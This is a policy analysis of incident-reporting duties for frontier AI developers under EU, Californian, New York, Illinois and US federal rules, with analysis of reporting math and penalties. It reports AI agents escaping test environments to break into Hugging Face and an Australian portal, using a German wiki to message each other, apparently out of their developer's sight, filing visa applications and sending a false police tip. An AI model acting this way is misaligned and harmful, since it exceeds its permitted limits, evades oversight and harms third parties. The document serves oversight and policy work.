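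None of the three categories covers incidents as such. The Medicare breach could count as evidence of a capability of concern, because the agent got into a server on its own, but the agreement is voluntary. These accounts also predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether members warned one another that summer.

Other developers remain outside the agreement, although the Forum plans to try sharing with some of them. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shared incident data with other companies. In August 2026, a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share information about threats from AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

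Governments are not yet part of the Forum's agreement either. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels with the American government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. Even with that guidance, the information would go to the developers' home state, not to a country like Australia.

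The Forum also wants to prevent private sharing from triggering a legal duty to report, because such a duty would make companies share less. That concern is reasonable, but without some other route to the authorities, all six members could know about a danger before any government did.

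## What companies must report in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. If either article covers the incidents of 2026, it is Article 55.

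### Article 73 and high-risk systems

If a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, its provider must tell the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. These authorities are the national bodies that check whether products are safe. An AI system counts as high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device.

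According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident, or that it probably did. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in the ordinary case
- ten days if somebody has died
- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states

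A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. OpenAI wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting Services Australia. Article 73 would have allowed it to send a short report first, but would still have required that report by the deadline.

The provider must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before it tells the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find later. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

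The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early-warning system meant to help authorities spot harmful patterns. The Act called for the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until that September.

Article 73 was due to start on 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives that date. But nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for systems that are high-risk because of their use now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems covered by existing product law start on 2 August 2028. Systems in the first category that are already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if somebody substantially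 modifies them later.

Orrick does not address Article 73 separately, so a lawyer might argue that its start date did not change. In practice, the reporting duty presumably starts with the other rules for high-risk systems, because it binds only the providers of those systems. Either way, the duty had little effect in 2026.

### Article 55 and the most advanced models

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes these as the most advanced models, whose possible harms include cyber-attacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. They must also report to national authorities "as appropriate"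 (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Companies can sign this set of voluntary commitments to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code allows two days for critical infrastructure incidents and ten for deaths, the same limits as Article 73.

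A signatory's report under the Code covers the incident's dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final version within 60 days of the resolution. This resembles the nuclear convention's quick notice followed by a fuller account.

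OpenAI has signed the whole Code. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can do so in another way and could argue that a slower report involved no "undue" delay.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, by a compliance consultant (Hennis, 2026), points out that the Act never mentions near misses but the Code does so three times. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to revise their safety framework or their report on a model because of them. They do not have to file an incident report about one. If an agent tries to get into a foreign government's system and fails, the developer should therefore include the attempt in its own risk assessment, but the AI Office may not hear about it at the time.

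The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It also stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains a similar statement. This offers some reassurance to a company whose lawyers fear that reporting an event concedes that it was serious. But it is much weaker than a safe harbour, because the company's liability stays the same and the disclaimer would not by itself stop a plaintiff from relying on the facts in the report.

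The maximum fine for breaching Article 55 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives the same figures for breaches of Article 73. The 3% figure applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €9 billion, the maximum is €270 million. In the worked example on liability, a company with a 10% risk of exposure would have to face a penalty of about that size before it would rather report than stay silent. However, €270 million is the legal maximum, and a company deciding whether to report will consider the fine it actually expects.

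### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, and there are two separate grounds for doubt.

One is severity. In the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
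- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at a software platform fits none of these neatly. It might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental-rights rules if the intruder accessed personal data. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined and that industry has complained about this. The Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters thought some break-ins would qualify.

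The other doubt, and the one that has drawn more argument, is whether the Act covered the models at all. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. A legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), sets out the case that such models are exempt, by combining three definitions:

1. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
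2. A "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark.
3. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.

If nobody has placed the model on the market, nobody counts as its provider under the Act, so nobody has to report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, quotes him saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

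The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Some academic and legal writers also reject the idea that unreleased models are automatically exempt. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is out of scope. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

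The Commission's analogy explains why it wants this power but does less to show where the Act grants it. An escaped agent may do a lot of damage in the EU even if its developer has not offered anyone a model. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, may provide a better argument. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the rights of individuals are not affected. An agent that breaks into another company's servers arguably fails the last condition. But a recital only helps to interpret the Act and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

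The exemption also looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on which OpenAI built some of the agents. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI was its provider, but it is unclear whether testing a marketed model counts as exempt research.

The answer matters beyond Hugging Face because most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during training or testing. If Scannell is right, Article 55 does not cover the incidents where the developer is most likely to have the only evidence, and reporting them is voluntary. If the Commission is right, the duty to report depends on whether the escaped agent affects the EU market, and the developer must judge this from its own logs, perhaps before it has contacted the people affected.

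### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is a public registry of software for the programming language Ruby. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

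A week later a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to comply with EU rules. It also acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report rather narrowly.

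OpenAI filed no report, but it may not have been required to. If the researchers are right and the agents tried to exploit the flaw but failed, the RubyGems incident was a near miss, which Article 55 does not cover. If the agents got in and did serious damage, a report may have been due. OpenAI has most of the evidence about what happened, and it also decides first whether the incident met the reporting threshold.

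Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. One outlet may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant.

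If OpenAI did file that report, it went further than the law seems to require, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. Hennis suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid looking bad by reading the definition narrowly just after telling the public that its disclosure practices needed to expand. In mid-September the company announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

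| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office | Main doubt about the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Whether the Act covers an unreleased model |
| RubyGems | No | Whether there was serious harm |
| German wiki | Sources conflict | Whether there was any harm |

Outside researchers discovered both the wiki takeover and the RubyGems activity. The Next Web sees this as a weakness of the regime, since a provider cannot report what it has missed. The AI Office has opened other channels. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Like the unofficial sources that WHO may use, these channels let people other than the company required to report start the process.

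### The AI Office's requests for information

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to the two companies about the break-ins. Its power to compel answers began two days later. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information", to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

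In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the topics were security, evaluation by outsiders, and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about their own incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews. It has not said publicly what was missing, though its questions give some indication. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security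 and safety practices. A voluntary account of one well-known break-in would not fully answer any of these questions. The AI Office's scientific advisers had also warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported.

A company also risks a fine if it leaves something out of its answer to a formal request, but faces no comparable penalty for omissions from a document it volunteers. Under Article 91, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

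Press accounts have often called these requests an investigation. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" both companies, and Constantin's article uses the same word. In early December, however, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

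A request for information is not an accusation, and most of the companies that received one in August had no known incident. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that providers who refuse access face fines. The Commission can later order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

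Formal proceedings might rest on a duty other than reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let the Commission pursue a company that had reported an incident promptly, though the Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption. A company deciding whether to report must therefore consider that its report could lead to a case on other grounds.

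Even with a thorough report, the AI Office depends on the company's own account of what happened. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

### An American company and 27 governments

In both older treaties, a foreign government hears of an event through the government of the country where it happened. Under Article 55, however, OpenAI, an American company, must report directly to a European regulator, without going through an American agency. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

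The EU has this leverage because developers want to sell in its market. It got less from them before it had legal powers. For example, the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The American government can also retaliate. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The Commission may have to consider a similar reaction before it fines an American AI developer.

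Whom a national authority must tell about a report depends on which article applies. Under Article 73, it must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action. If it evaluates a system, finds that it breaks the rules, and thinks the problem extends beyond its own territory, it must also inform the other member states. It must also inform them if a high-risk system complies with the rules but is still dangerous, and in that case it must include the system's origin and supply chain.

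The Digital Omnibus changes this route for the largest developers. The AI Office will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive the serious incident reports about them. If OpenAI one day sells a high-risk system built on one of its models, its Article 73 reports will also go to the AI Office.

Under Article 55, a single report to the AI Office could inform all 27 member states, but the Act does not guarantee that it will. The provider tells national authorities only "as appropriate". Articles 88 to 91, on the supervision of general-purpose models, give the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duty and do not require the AI Office to forward each report. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers, but it can do so only if it already knows of a problem. The AI Office must tell the Board when it requests information or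 takes other measures after a warning from its scientific panel. In November the AI Office also gave an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups an overview of technological developments that included incidents. This overview may be useful for policy, but is probably too general and too late for an agency that needs to secure a server.

The AI Office takes the place of the home state in the chain from company to affected state. If it passed on 80% of reports, then with the earlier illustrative figures of 60% for detection and 50% for reporting, a member state would learn of 24% of incidents (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8), twice the starting value of 12%. The gain comes from assuming that an EU body is more willing than a foreign government to warn EU countries, which seems reasonable but is untested. There is also a new risk that the AI Office overlooks or withholds a report, in which case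 as many as 27 governments miss the warning at once.

If the Medicare portal had belonged to Portugal's health service and the Act had covered OpenAI's experimental model, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have passed by 17 August, because OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. That was 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. Neither Article 73 nor Article 55(1)(c) requires a company to warn the victim, so the Portuguese agency would have had to rely on the AI Office, or on OpenAI volunteering the information, to learn that its server was open. It is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the real breach in Australia even to the AI Office, because under the Commission's reading the duty depends on an effect on the EU market, and there is no sign that the breach had one.

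## What companies must report in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, and the American law that binds them most directly is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It has required frontier developers to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed one, so the federal government relies on voluntary guidance and political pressure.

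### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four situations:

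- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

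A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

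The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later.

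Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A research group like Transluce could therefore file a report on a company's agents, but the Office would not have to review it.

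Large developers must also send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This duty applies even when no harm has occurred, so it could give the state an early view of unreleased models. But it covers only assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if assessments create a reporting duty and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

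Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending on two days of its log search. In the worked example on liability, reporting cost the company $30 million, and being exposed after staying silent also cost $30 million, before any penalty for concealment. With a $1 million penalty added, reporting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of exposure is above 30/31, or about 97%.

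Confidentiality may be a stronger incentive to report than the fine. Reports are exempt from public records requests, so customers may never hear of them. If that saved the company the full $10 million in business it would otherwise lose, the threshold would fall to 20 / 31, or 65%. However, the exemption does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the report in a lawsuit, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Commission's statement that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing.

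The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the Office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will go to the legislature and the governor in anonymised and aggregated form. The news outlet CalMatters points out that the public will not learn which models were involved. A foreign government reading the report probably could not tell whether an incident had affected its own systems.

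### Why the attack on Hugging Face probably fell short

Arnold and Llerena compared the Hugging Face attack with the definition of a critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody died or was hurt, so the parts of the definition that require death or injury don't apply. The financial harm was also far below $1 billion. Even the computing power Hugging Face demanded from OpenAI was worth a tenth of that.

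The remaining category, deception, requires several conditions to hold at once. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the developer. But they may simply have used every means they had, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about evaluations is easier to meet, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not design the test to elicit an attack on a real company.

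Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. It is still reasonable to argue that the condition was met, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. The condition also concerns risk, so the limited losses do not settle whether it was met. But the statute does not specify the baseline for the increase or how large it must be, and a company's lawyers could easily argue that the attack revealed a risk everyone already knew about rather than increased it.

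Most of the other 2026 incidents fit the definition even less well. The agent in the Medicare portal got past an Australian agency's restrictions, but there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so if it deceived anyone, it deceived the police and not its developer. The agents that passed messages through a German wiki may come closest, if they did so to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, but the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the definition.

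A company often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone investigates it. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require this information before a report, since reporting is supposed to produce it. They would require a report for either loss of control or deception alone, even without harm, and would add unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures.

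SB 53 avoids the main doubt about the EU's rules. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, OpenAI could argue that it had never placed its research model on the market. That argument would not work in California, because SB 53 covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. But SB 53's severity threshold is so high that an agent can break into a company or a foreign ministry without coming near it.

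### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amendment with the final wording on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' law, SB 315, followed on 6 July (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420. Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. The states differ mainly in who receives the report and how quickly companies must file it.

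| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
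| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

In Illinois, the duty to report incidents appears to begin when the Act takes effect in 2027, because the Act's section on incident reports has no delayed start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028, but the Act sets that date for safety frameworks and audits.

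The New York and Illinois deadlines can also start before a company is certain that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. OpenAI waited to contact Services Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but under these tests it could not have waited until it was certain. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the statute does not define.

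If the Medicare breach had qualified as a reportable incident, and OpenAI knew enough to trigger the reporting deadlines when it documented the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. California's deadline would have expired on 27 August, 14 days before the email.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined a "safety incident" more broadly than the final law, to include autonomous behaviour by a model and failures of its controls, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The attack on Hugging Face would have been more likely to count under that definition. The bill's maximum fines were also ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency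 bill*. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's narrower definition. New York's new office can make rules, so it may be able to clarify some of the terms.

Victims cannot sue under either new law. Illinois' Act rules out private claims for violations, and so does New York's, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an annual independent audit. The audit will cover compliance with the section on safety frameworks, while the reporting duty is in a separate section. But a framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could at least notice if a company has no working method for finding them.

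### Federal rules written for other purposes

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Some older rules may apply to an AI incident if it is also the kind of event they were written for.

The four-day securities rule covers material cybersecurity incidents that endanger a listed company's own systems or the information in them. If a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim may have to tell its investors while the developer does not. Hugging Face and OpenAI were private companies, so neither had to report under this rule. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, and the rule will apply to it if its shares are listed.

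Data-breach laws in all 50 states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, as Merken and Scarcella explain. Federal rules add duties for some industries, including health care and finance. Most of the known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. The Medicare portal held aggregate figures, so a breach of a similar portal in the United States would probably not have triggered these laws either.

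One set of rules was written to protect investors and the other to protect people whose data leaked, so neither was meant to protect a foreign agency that has an open server.

### What Washington asked for in autumn 2026

The White House began with an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in late September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. These could help companies detect incidents, but a company could detect one without telling any government.

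In early October, President Trump named the leaders of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. They include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Anthropic then disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, which prompted the task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

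"Immediately" is stricter than any deadline in state law, but without a statute the task force cannot fine a company for reporting late. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. For a company that sells worldwide, export controls could be far more costly than a $1 million fine. They are also less predictable, because a company cannot look up which omissions would lead to them.

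Hoefer reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting in mid-October, put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. He does not appear to have published one by early December. If the 120 days in Stan's headline started with that meeting, they will end in February 2027. The process will have to settle what counts as an incident, which agency receives the report and what officials may do with it, all of which a company that has to disclose "immediately" must currently guess.

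Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company and not a strong source, describes the task force also urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for developers that report critical incidents. This safe harbour would be partial because it would cover only the federal agencies' own penalties.

### A broad definition in voluntary guidance

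On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models, and stresses that it is voluntary.

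*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or weakens human oversight. The action need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's resulting actions count as instructed and are not primarily a control incident.

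The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a server, but a control incident can also be an unauthorised payment or message. The document also defines near misses as events that did not become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

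The agencies' definition covers most of the 2026 cases, but the state definition covers very few of them. The table applies both definitions to cases from earlier sections. The classifications are judgements based on the published facts, not official findings.

| Event | Critical safety incident under state law? | Control incident under the federal practices? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes |
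| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Very probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents fail to get into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | No | At least a near miss |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | No | Yes |
| A Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | No | No, because people directed the tool |

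The last three practices concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. The document also recommends that developers set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to ask a developer whether the attacking agent belonged to that developer. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates ways to share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies, and calls for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. Such logs would help companies reconstruct a breach weeks later.

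Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, since one of the practices covers contact with affected parties, but victims cannot make a developer follow it.

State law could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that opt into it. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's, but it violates state law if it breaks the federal standard. Illinois has a similar rule, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. A company would have little reason to opt in if it had to report many more incidents under the federal definition than under the state's.

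### Congress and the future of the state laws

Congress had several proposals before it in September. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. A Senate proposal would give companies a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that they had done so.

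Neither had become law by the end of November. In early December, two House subcommittees were still taking evidence on AI-enabled cyber incidents. One witness, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked for congressional leadership to strengthen the country's institutions (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The order relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois still passed its law seven months later. But Congress could override all three state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

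If Congress overrode the state laws, the effect on reporting would depend on what replaced them. A federal duty that defined incidents much as the agencies do would cover far more incidents than the state laws do now. Without a federal duty, the United States would have no statute that requires developers to report AI incidents as such.

### State reports and foreign governments

None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify a foreign government or the victim. A disaster abroad could still be reportable, because the definitions do not specify where the 50 people or the $1 billion of property must be. If a model caused mass casualties in Sydney, its developer would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services in Sacramento.

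The 24-hour rule is a possible exception. A developer must warn an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the texts do not restrict this to American authorities. If an agent were about to shut down a hospital in Melbourne, the Australian police would be the obvious choice. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents that pose a risk of death or serious injury, and a developer could probably comply by calling an American agency instead.

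Illinois will also require large developers to name three contacts, one of whom must handle questions from the state agency "or other governmental entities". The nuclear convention has similar contact points. But Illinois will publish the list of developers without the contact details, so a foreign official who wanted to reach a contact would have to ask the state first.

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for agreements with foreign powers. States do cooperate informally with other countries, on climate policy for example, but a disaster agency in California or Illinois has no standing role in warning a foreign government such as Australia's. The California and Illinois lists of bodies that may receive a report go no further than the federal government, while New York's refers to "other governmental entities".

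A report made to a US state therefore normally needs an extra step before it reaches another country. In the earlier chain, with detection at 60%, reporting at 50% and onward sharing at 40%, the affected country learned of 12% of incidents. Suppose a state law raises reporting to 90%, but the state forwards only half of the reports to the federal government. The affected country then learns of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10.8%, slightly less than before. If the company reported 90% of the incidents it detected directly to the federal government, the figure would be 21.6%. These figures assume that every incident is reportable, but the state definition excludes most of the incidents known from 2026.

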